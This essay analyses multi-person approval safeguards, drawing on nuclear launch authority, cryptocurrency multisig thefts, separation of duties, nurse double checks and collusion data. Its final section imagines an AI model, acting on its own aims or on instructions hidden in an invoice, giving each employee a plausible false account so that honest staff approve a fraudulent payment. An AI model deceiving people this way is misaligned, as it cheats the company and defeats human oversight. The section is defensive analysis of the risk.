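In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training as a launch officer in California. After class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order had come "from a sane president" (the wording in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*). The instructor asked him to put the question in writing. The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation and told him that he had no need to know. Hering replied that he did "have a need to know, because I am a human being". After he exhausted his appeals,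 the Air Force made him retire, and he became a long-haul truck driver.

Hering told Radiolab that he had been "very satisfied" with the checks on the crews, but he was troubled that his training did not cover checks on the president. In his letter, he wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience". The head of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, wrote, however, that Hering had attached a personal condition to every promise to turn the key, such as being convinced that the launch was legal or morally necessary. Hering denies having said this.

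The case for removing Hering rests on deterrence, the idea that an enemy will hold back if it is sure of retaliation. Sonya McMullen, a former launch officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side doubts the response. If a crew launches only when convinced, somebody might talk it out of launching. Giving crews discretion would not have helped someone who wanted to persuade them to launch without authorisation, though, because they would still have needed the codes. And if there had been a check at the top of the chain of command, the Air Force could have answered Hering's question by telling him about it, without giving crews any discretion. Blair told Slate decades later that nobody had come up with an answer to the question.

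### Whether a second official should have to agree

Several reformers want to add such a check, mostly for first strikes. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in 2025 would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first without the approval of Congress. Representative Scott Peters proposed that the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

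The reformers accept that a president under nuclear attack has no time to seek consent. A first strike usually allows more time, and its consequences are at least as grave. Lieu told Radiolab that he and Markey wrote an earlier version of their bill before the 2016 election, expecting it to bind Hillary Clinton. He said they wrote it because no single person should have such power.

Knight-Boyle lists the objections to giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief. The veto may be unconstitutional. The official might be dead or unreachable in a crisis, or might disagree with the president and leave the country unable to respond to an attack. The defence secretary may also be a weak check, having been appointed by the president.

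Worries that an official might be absent or that officials might deadlock matter mainly for retaliation. If they fail to agree on a first strike, no strike happens, which is what the reformers want. The objection that the second official lacks independence is harder to answer. A defence secretary owes the job to the president, can lose it at any time, and will probably have heard the same briefing. Congress would be more independent, but it is slower, and its power to restrict the president in wartime is disputed.

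The exception for an attack is another weak point. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether the country was under attack. Someone who wanted to bypass the second official could try to convince the president that the exception applied.

She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate the weapons. Her argument seems stronger for retaliation than for first strikes. Dumbacher reports that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills.

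### Submarine B-59

The most famous story of a colleague preventing a nuclear launch comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's compartments had reached 50°C, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly thought that war had begun. In the popular version, he wanted to fire the torpedo but needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

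Accounts of the rule differ. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* says that all three officers had to agree. According to The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, had a say only because he happened to be aboard. The National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, says that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. It also summarises an account in which an officer on a sister submarine warned his captain that the torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters.

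Arkhipov's refusal is doubtful too. The story goes back to Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on B-59. In his recollections, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouts that they will "blast them now", then controls his anger and decides to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov does not describe Arkhipov blocking a vote.

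Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines and did not witness the crisis himself, placed it after B-59 had surfaced. As the National Security Archive (2022) retells his account, American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights and guns. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

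In his only known public account, a talk in 1997, Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare a nuclear torpedo or any refusal of his own. He said that the searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who could not give orders until he could see that the planes were firing past the submarine. But Arkhipov was giving the official version, and he resented the press reports about the torpedo. Peace News compares Orlov's story with those of two other officers from B-59 and finds that all three officers said Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged. The evidence that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo is therefore stronger than the evidence that Arkhipov vetoed it.

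If all three officers did have to agree, one refusal was enough to prevent a launch, whereas six refusals in a Minuteman squadron might not be. But someone still had to refuse, and Arkhipov was aboard only one of the submarines. In Ketov's version, he helped because he had seen signals that Savitsky had missed. Three officers in the same hot compartment, hearing the same explosions, could easily have made the same mistake. Arkhipov also reportedly prevented the launch by persuading a colleague, which a rule against approvers influencing one another would have forbidden.

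### Scott Sagan on the risks of adding guards

Adding more people may not make a procedure safer, even if one dissenter can be enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways.

The first is a common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats every safeguard at once. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the attackers. If one guard in a hundred were a traitor, a force of ten would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a force of fifty about 39 per cent.

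The second is shirking. People make less effort when they think others will do the job, and they take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected become overconfident and take bigger risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation. As the organisation hired guards, security improved at first but then fell before reaching its target, because infiltration grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system easy for an infiltrator to exploit. The decline follows fairly directly from the model's assumption that the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew. An organisation that expanded its vetting along with its guard force might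 avoid the decline.

Sagan's critics mostly accepted that the mechanisms exist and disputed how much they matter. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect each other's performance, and extended the point to almost any safety-critical job. Ghaffarzadegan summarises other replies. Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe.

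The traitor problem applies only partly to approvers. A disloyal guard can let attackers in, but a disloyal approver whose consent is required in addition to everyone else's can only block an action or fail to block it. The risk grows when an organisation enlarges the pool of approvers without raising the number who must agree. If two votes are required, a persuader facing two crews has to win over both, while one facing five crews can succeed with any of ten pairs.

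The problem of shirking carries over more fully. The historian Alex Wellerstein imagined for Radiolab how an officer in the middle of the launch chain might reason: "If it got to him it must be a legitimate order, right?" Each person can assume that someone else has checked the order when nobody has. Giving every approver something different to verify would make shirking harder, much as the warning system uses satellites and radars to observe the same missile in different ways.

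## Cryptocurrency thefts that had the required signatures

The cryptocurrency exchange Drift let any two of five people hand over control of its systems, much as any two of the five crews in a Minuteman squadron can cast the votes for a launch. In April 2026 a thief obtained two signatures and took about $280 million. The thief exploited the fact that Drift's signers had to understand what each request would do, whereas a launch officer only has to compare codes.

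Both arrangements are k-of-n rules, under which an action goes ahead once any k of n approvers consent. In cryptocurrency, software enforces the rule. Each approver has a private key, a secret number used to produce digital signatures, and the software carries out any request that has enough valid signatures. It can't check whether the signers knew what they were approving, and usually no bank can reverse the payment afterwards.

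### Two signatures out of five

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, ran on Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Its Security Council of five signers held administrative powers over the exchange. In statements quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift said the attacker had prepared for weeks before seizing those powers on 1 April. Drift reported no flaw in its programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret phrases behind the signers' keys, so the signatures were apparently genuine. The security firm QuillAudits reports in *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) that the attacker had manipulated two of the five signers into approving harmful transactions in advance.

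*Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) contrasts the Drift theft with the usual North Korean method of winning people's trust to get private information from them. The attacker instead needed signers' consent, so a signer could follow the standard advice never to reveal a key and still approve the theft.

Two other features of the procedure helped the attacker. Transactions on Solana normally expire, but the attacker used a legitimate feature that keeps them valid. BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* points out that Drift also had no delay between approval and execution. According to the security firm BlockSec, the attacker held the signed approvals until the chosen moment, then took control in two quick steps. The attacker then made the exchange accept a worthless token as collateral, loosened its withdrawal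 limits, and borrowed real assets. QuillAudits reports that the vaults were empty in less than 12 minutes. Even a short waiting period would have given the other three signers a chance to object.

Drift changed its signing group on 27 March, five days before the theft, but Four Pillars, a research firm, says that the attacker regained access to signers in the new group. The new group still needed only two signatures, and its approvals could still be saved and used later.

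Drift had not published a full account of the theft when BlockSec wrote its analysis, so it was unclear what the two signers thought they were approving. They may have believed the same false story, or the attacker may have deceived each of them separately. Which of these happened affects how much protection a third signature would have added.

### How the number of approvers changes the odds

Suppose a persuader can approach all *n* approvers, who are independent, and has the same probability *p* of winning over each one. The chance that at least *k* of them consent is

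P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. For a two-of-five rule, it is quicker to start from 1 and subtract the chances that nobody consents and that exactly one person does. If *p* is 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 26 per cent.

The table gives the persuader's chance of success for three values of *p*. Nobody has measured *p* for people who sign cryptocurrency transactions. The 48 per cent value is the AI's conversion rate in experiments on political opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues. The last column gives the chance that a sound request is approved if each approver is available and willing to sign 90 per cent of the time.

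| Rule | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 48% | Sound request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 20% | 48% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 4% | 23% | 81% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 26% | 79% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 46% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 16% | 92% |
| 5-of-5 | below 0.001% | 0.03% | 2.5% | 59% |

Requiring two of five approvers is safer than relying on one person if the chance of persuading each approver, *p*, is below about 13 per cent. Above that, it is less safe, because the persuader has five people to try and needs only two of them. (The two rules are equally safe when (1 − p)³(1 + 4p) = 1, which gives *p* ≈ 0.131.) Requiring three of five is safer than a single approver until *p* reaches 50 per cent.

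An organisation might still choose two-of-five because it hardly ever delays a sound request. Drift may have chosen it for this reason, since an exchange sometimes needs to act quickly when several signers are asleep or travelling. But three-of-five is only slightly slower. At a *p* of 20 per cent, it is almost as hard to get past as two-of-two, and it lets through 99 per cent of sound requests, compared with 81 per cent for two-of-two.

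Some signers are easier to persuade than others, and a low threshold lets a persuader approach only those. Suppose two of five signers would each independently give way half the time and the other three never would. Under a two-of-five rule, the persuader can avoid the three careful signers and succeed 25 per cent of the time. If the rule required three signatures, the persuader would always fail, because at least one would have to come from a signer who never gives way.

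The figures in the table also assume that a refusal has no consequences. Suppose instead that the persuader approaches the five signers one at a time, that each gives way 20 per cent of the time, and that any report of a suspicious request ends the attempt. If everyone who refuses reports the request, the first two signers must both give way, and the persuader's chance of success under two-of-five falls from 26 to 4 per cent. If only half of those who refuse report it, the chance is about 10 per cent. Reporting refusals adds a lot of protection without requiring more signatures. This works only if the signers have somewhere to report requests and the persuader can't keep each conversation private.

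### Approvals that stay valid

If approvals never expire, a persuader can work on the signers over weeks and keep each approval obtained. Suppose two of five signers must approve, and the persuader approaches all five once a week for ten weeks, with a 5 per cent chance of success each time. If approvals stay valid, each signer has a 40 per cent chance of giving way at least once, and the persuader has a 67 per cent chance of collecting two signatures. If approvals lapse after a week, two signers must give way in the same week, and the chance of that happening over the ten weeks falls to 20 per cent.

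The example probably understates the value of expiry, because a signer who has second thoughts can let an expiring approval lapse. At Drift, a signer who became uneasy would have had to realise that the approval was still usable and then get it cancelled. Someone may also use a stored approval in circumstances the signer did not consider. A person may reasonably agree to an action on Monday and object to it the following week, after the facts have changed.

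Expiry times can be inconvenient, because signers in different time zones may need more than a few minutes to gather signatures, and some organisations want to prepare transactions in advance. Those are reasons to set a longer expiry time, perhaps a day or two, but they don't justify having none.

### One false screen at Bybit

Additional approvers give much less protection when they all rely on the same information. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

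The Bybit theft also had the required signatures. The thieves had altered the signers' screens to show a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, with the correct destination. The transaction that the signers actually approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Each signer could have read the screen carefully and still reached the same wrong conclusion.

The false display was a common cause of error. To see how much this matters, take two approvers who must both sign, and a persuader who misleads each of them 20 per cent of the time. Suppose half of the persuader's attempts work through something the approvers share, so that each of these attempts misleads both people or neither. The other half work on each approver separately. The chance of getting both signatures is then

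0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12.

The failure rate is 12 per cent, three times the 4 per cent for independent approvers. Requiring five signatures out of five would lower it only to about 10 per cent, and adding more signatures could not lower it below 10 per cent, because shared attempts alone produce that failure rate. Reducing shared attempts from a half of all attempts to a quarter would lower the failure rate to 8 per cent with the original two approvers.

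Under a two-of-five rule, the common cause slightly reduces the persuader's chance of success, from 26 per cent to 23. An attempt that misleads either everyone or nobody has the same chance of success as an attempt on one person, and at these odds one approver is less likely to be misled than at least two of five. Raising the threshold and varying what the approvers see would still be better than giving all five the same screen.

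The Bybit attack worked almost entirely through one display, so adding more signers who used that display would hardly have helped. A second signer who checked the transaction on a separate device with different software could have helped, if the device described the transaction in terms that person understood. A signer shown only a long string of code would have been in the same position as the two signers at Drift, who approved something they did not understand.

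### Signatures without signers at Binance

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, apparently without persuading anyone to approve a payment. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked. According to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), "Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote." Exchanges keep some of their money in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and can pay customers without a person approving each withdrawal. One of Binance's hot wallets had processed more than 31 million transactions, far too many for people to check individually.

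The thieves persuaded a Binance engineer who was not an approver. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the exchange's own investigation. In September a supposed project director contacted the engineer through a real job-hunting site, after seeing on his profile where he worked. An interviewer then shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to gain his trust. During the second interview, the engineer was told to download an assignment, which contained malicious software, onto his work computer.

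Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the engineer was looking for a new job and that the interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. They later used stolen credentials to get the exchange's systems to sign their transfers.

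The approach was tailored to the engineer, who had no reason to connect a coding test with approving payments. A k-of-n rule would not have protected Binance if the same compromised systems could supply all the signatures. An organisation working out how many people a thief must win over has to count everyone whose computer or credentials can be used to produce a signature, as well as those with formal authority to approve.

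Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that companies should expect employees to attend job interviews during working hours. He recommended controlling what employees can download and run on work laptops, but admitted that developers' machines are among the hardest to restrict. Such controls would protect the company even when an engineer believes the interviewer.

Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. The attempts presumably differed in seriousness, but a persistent attacker doesn't have to succeed on the first try. If a two-of-two rule fails 4 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Against a single approver who gives way 20 per cent of the time, the attacker has almost an even chance after three.

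Binance's findings are preliminary, and outside experts are due to review them, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The FBI has blamed North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it.

### Why stopping needs a lower threshold

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to talk people into an action, but if the same rule applies to stopping the action, it also makes it easier to talk them out of intervening. Suppose an exchange needs two officers to sign before it can freeze a suspicious transfer. A thief has to persuade only one of them not to sign. If each officer independently gives way 20 per cent of the time, the thief succeeds 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if one officer could freeze the transfer alone.

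If any one of five officers can freeze the transfer, the thief has to persuade all five, and the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. In general, if stopping something takes *s* signatures out of *n*, a persuader must win over n − s + 1 people to keep it going. Requiring fewer signatures to stop an action therefore makes the persuader's task harder, as does requiring more to approve it.

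The 0.03 per cent is a best case because it assumes that the five officers judge independently. Five officers looking at the same falsified screen may all see no reason to stop the transfer. If half of all attempts mislead either everyone or nobody, as in the earlier example, the thief's chance goes back up to about 10 per cent.

The response to the Binance theft shows how useful it can be for one party to be able to stop something alone. Tether and Circle issue digital dollars, and each can freeze its own tokens without waiting for the other. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites the analysis firm TRM Labs, Tether froze about $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves also held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

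Binance itself was slower. The thieves had set up permissions that let them move money outside the normal withdrawal system, so suspending withdrawals did not stop them. Radar Digital reports that the exchange had spread signing power across several parts of its system, so no single key could cancel those permissions at once. Engineers had to devise a special procedure, and the last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first. The obstacle was technical, and no official had to be persuaded, but it came from an arrangement meant to prevent thieves from moving money with one stolen key.

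Letting any one person stop an action helps persuaders who want to block it. If any of five people can halt a payment and each gives way 20 per cent of the time, somebody who wants to disrupt honest business succeeds 67 per cent of the time. Tether and Circle could also freeze an innocent customer's money by mistake, and many people buy cryptocurrency because they don't want a company to have that power.

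How low to set the threshold for a freeze depends on which mistake is worse. The designers of the Minuteman system worried that crews might refuse a genuine order, so they made a launch hard to block. For most payments, an unnecessary delay of a few hours does far less damage than an irreversible theft, so a freeze should be easy to start but expire after a limited time. Lifting it early should take as many signatures as approving the payment did, since a persuader who can't prevent a freeze may try to talk someone into ending it.

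The same reasoning applies to changing the safeguards. At Drift, two signatures were enough to gain the power to loosen withdrawal limits. The exchange could have let any two signers tighten those limits but required four to loosen them. With a *p* of 20 per cent, the chance of getting four signatures is 0.7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for two.

Drift could also have kept its two-of-five rule but let any signer cancel a request during a short delay. If each unpersuaded signer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the request and cancelling it, the persuader's chance of success falls from 26 per cent to about 4 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, it falls only to about 20 per cent, so the signers need an alert about every pending request, in words they can understand.

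## Separation of duties in company payments

The signers at Drift and Bybit all had to answer the same question, which was whether a transaction should go through. Companies usually divide a payment differently. Under separation of duties, they split one task into steps that no single person may carry out alone, and each step raises its own question. When a company buys a £40,000 pump, four employees might divide the work like this:

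| Step | What the employee has to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The company agreed to buy the pump | The contract |
| Approval | The pump arrived and the price is right | The delivery note and the invoice |
| Release | The bank account belongs to the supplier | A call to a number already on file |
| Reconciliation | The money that left matches the records | The bank's own statement |

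A forged invoice may fool the person who approves the payment, but it won't fool an employee who phones the supplier to check it. A thief therefore needs several different lies, and each has to match something the thief doesn't control. Having two people read the same invoice gives much less protection, because one good forgery can fool them both.

Many companies use maker-checker controls, under which one person (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) must approve it before the money moves. This gives more protection when the checker finds the contract and confirms the bank details separately, because the checker then has evidence that did not come from the maker. A checker who only compares the screen with the maker's form will approve any payment that the maker was deceived into entering.

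Dividing the work also leaves each employee with only a partial view of the purchase, and nobody in the table has to ask whether the company needs a pump. Reconciliation happens after the money has gone, so it can stop a fraud from continuing but can't prevent the first loss.

David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, brought separation of duties from bookkeeping into computer security. Military policies concentrated on secrecy, but Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about keeping their records accurate. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* reproduce the rule that no user, even one authorized to change data, may change it in a way that harms the company's assets. This rule suits the problem of persuasion because persuaders look for people who already have authority.

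Two mechanisms enforce the rule: users may change records only through trusted programs, and no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive process. *Commercial Security*, a summary of the argument, adds that a company can check many of its records by counting its stock or money.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, made Nick Leeson general manager and head trader of its Singapore futures business in 1992. His managers thought he was making low-risk profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, but he was also making large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds and losing money on them.

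Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, which processed the paperwork for trades. *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995) explains that this let him alter the records of his own trades and put the losses in secret accounts. Other people worked in the back office, but they took orders from him. According to internal documents quoted in *The Independent*, he had told them to shred one copy of the paperwork for his secret account, number 88888, and give him the other. Giving the steps to different people is therefore not enough if they all answer to the same boss.

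Most of the money to cover the losses came from London. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that nobody there had independently checked the requests for it or tried to match them to known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers generally believed they were lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why those clients had apparently borrowed more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. Leeson's reports were false, and Clarke said that anyone who had examined the information supporting the requests should have found it meaningless.

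In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but the bank did not do it. By the end of the year, his hidden losses had passed £200 million. The group's recorded capital was then about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at that point. The head of the Singapore office did not accept that Leeson's duties should be split until February 1995. Late that month the losses reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed.

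A separate back office might not have caught Leeson quickly. He gave false information to the exchange's accounting system and to the external auditor, which judged the Singapore controls satisfactory. But no clients had really borrowed the money from London, and anyone who asked the supposed borrowers to confirm their loans would probably have found that out.

### The fake video meeting at Arup

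Leeson could falsify the records because he worked at the bank, but the thieves who stole about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm, were outsiders. In January 2024 an employee in the firm's Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the officer and other colleagues. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

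According to *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong Government to the city's legislature, police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer, so the colleagues on the call could not have answered a question. After giving the instructions, the fraudster found an excuse to end the meeting and sent further orders by instant message. A police inspector told The Standard that such fraudsters impersonate supervisors because subordinates don't usually interrupt them.

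The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. The same check before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss.

Little is public about Arup's payment controls, and the firm declined to give details during the police investigation. The Hong Kong Government says the employee "gave authorisation" for the transfers. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said the fraudsters had deceived people and had not compromised the firm's systems. These statements don't establish whether a second person had to approve the payments, whether anyone checked the five accounts, or whether somebody skipped a required step. Police said the fraudsters had told other employees to attend the meeting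 and had contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A second approver who attended the same meeting would have seen the same fake, much as Bybit's signers all saw the same false screen.

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, and to watch for anything abnormal in the picture. This might have exposed a recording in 2024, but it won't work against a good enough live fake. It also depends on a junior employee being willing to test a superior. Greig made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though he found it unconvincing. A rule that the employee must always phone head office on a number from the company's directory would work however good the fake was, and wouldn't require the employee to suspect anything.

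### When two nurses check a medicine

A second check may add little even when everyone is honest. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before one gives it to the patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer and the second confirms it. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving double-checked medicines and found that most second checks were not independent.

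Double checks can fail even when a nurse checks the right step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched staff treat simulated child patients and identified 29 errors that the double check could have caught. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it.

Staff often leave out most of the check. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. The shirking that Sagan described may partly explain this, but *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists more ordinary causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

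*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30 per cent. It also cites a review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers allow fewer errors than one. However, most of the studies comparing one checker with two had not established whether the checks were independent. Their weak results may therefore mean either that independent checking doesn't work or that hospitals seldom do it.

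A checker who receives a completed payment form sees the answer before checking it, much like a nurse who is told the answer before doing a check. A company could instead give the checker the contract and the supplier's file, have the checker enter the amount and account number without seeing the maker's entries, and use software to compare the two sets of entries. Minuteman crews do something similar when each officer decodes the message before they compare results. Entering the details twice would take longer, so a company might reserve it for large payments and changes to bank details.

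### Two officials and a bribe

Unlike nurses, approvers sometimes gain from a bad decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested whether a second official helps in that case. The four-eyes principle, which anti-corruption bodies often recommend, requires at least two people to take part in a decision.

The experiment had 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. The official could refuse the money, or accept it and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 tokens, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from other participants or from a charity. The same players met for ten rounds, and the instructions did not mention bribery.

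Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first voted separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. Any disagreement after that counted as a no, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Single officials completed corrupt deals 25 per cent of the time. Pairs did so 47 per cent of the time when each official received as much as a single official, and 42 per cent when they had to split the bribe. If the two officials had decided independently, each at the single official's rate, pairs would have completed corrupt deals about 6 per cent of the time.

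The first votes help to explain the difference. Corrupt deals on which both officials agreed from the start made up 24 per cent of all possible deals when each got the full bribe, and 22 per cent when they split it. That is close to the rate for single officials. The other corrupt deals came from pairs who had disagreed at first. Those disagreements ended in corruption 73 per cent of the time with the full bribe and 53 per cent with the split one, although the reluctant official had a veto throughout. If the first votes had been final, adding a second official would have made little difference either way. (People might of course vote differently if they knew that they couldn't change their minds.)

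The chat messages show how some of the reluctant officials were persuaded. Of 132 statements, 56 per cent were arguments for ways to earn more from the briber, and only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. When somebody raised the harm, an argument for profit followed in more than three-quarters of cases, and 82 per cent of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

The result applies best where both approvers stand to gain. A clerk and a manager who get nothing from a false invoice have no such reason to persuade each other to approve it. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €14, and the game included no chance of getting caught. Both officials judged the same question, so Schikora didn't test separation of duties itself. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. Requiring two people had no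 effect in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

An organisation could guard against the pattern Schikora found by recording each approver's first decision before the two talk. If they disagree, someone outside the pair could decide whether to make the payment. The two could still discuss it, but neither could determine the outcome by pressing the other to give in.

### Losses when several people collude

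Separating duties makes it harder to steal alone, but it does not stop people from conspiring. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding the organisations they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

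| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | A quarter of cases lost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

The median loss was almost six times as high with three or more perpetrators as with one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but the figures don't isolate the effect. Large schemes may need more people. Groups may also be more likely to include an executive, and frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees. The data also include only frauds that were discovered.

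Nearly half of the cases involved more than one person, so a company can't treat collusion as rare. Other employees made up 48 per cent of the accomplices and suppliers 29 per cent. A dishonest supplier can sign a genuine contract, send a false delivery note and answer the phone on the number on file. The bank statement would match the records too, so the payment would pass all four steps in the pump example, and only somebody who went to look for the pump would notice the fraud.

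### One model advising every role

An AI model that talked to the employees in every role might get the same result as these conspirators without any of the employees knowing about the fraud. Suppose the company buying the pump uses one model throughout. The model drafts the request, summarises the delivery note for the approver, tells the release clerk that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details, and matches the payment to the bank statement. It might be working towards a false payment because of its own aims, or because a thief has hidden instructions in an invoice. Each employee would get an account that made sense for their part of the job, so all four could act honestly and still make the false payment.

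The company would have four people in four roles, but the model would be involved in both the payments and the records, as Leeson was. Using a separate copy of the model for each step would not fix this, because copies tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic's trial showed. They may well make the same mistakes, and they may also follow the same hidden instructions.

In one respect, this would be easier than ordinary collusion. A human thief has to recruit accomplices and trust them to keep quiet, and anyone who refuses may report the attempt. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's data, and more than half of those tips came from employees. People who don't know they are taking part in a fraud have much less to report, although one of them may still notice something odd.

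It would be harder in another respect, because a model can't change how many pumps are in the warehouse or who answers the supplier's phone. But employees may accept the model's summary instead of looking at the evidence. Such a summary primes the checker, and the hospital studies suggest that primed checks are common even where staff know that a mistake could kill someone.

As a rough illustration, suppose that nine times in ten the model's false account gets past three employees who rely on it. A fourth employee then phones the supplier as an outside check, and the fraud gets past that call one time in five. The call reduces the fraud's success rate from 90 per cent to 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.2). A fifth employee who read the same summaries would hardly change that figure, but a second outside check, equally reliable and independent of the call, would reduce it to under 4 per cent.

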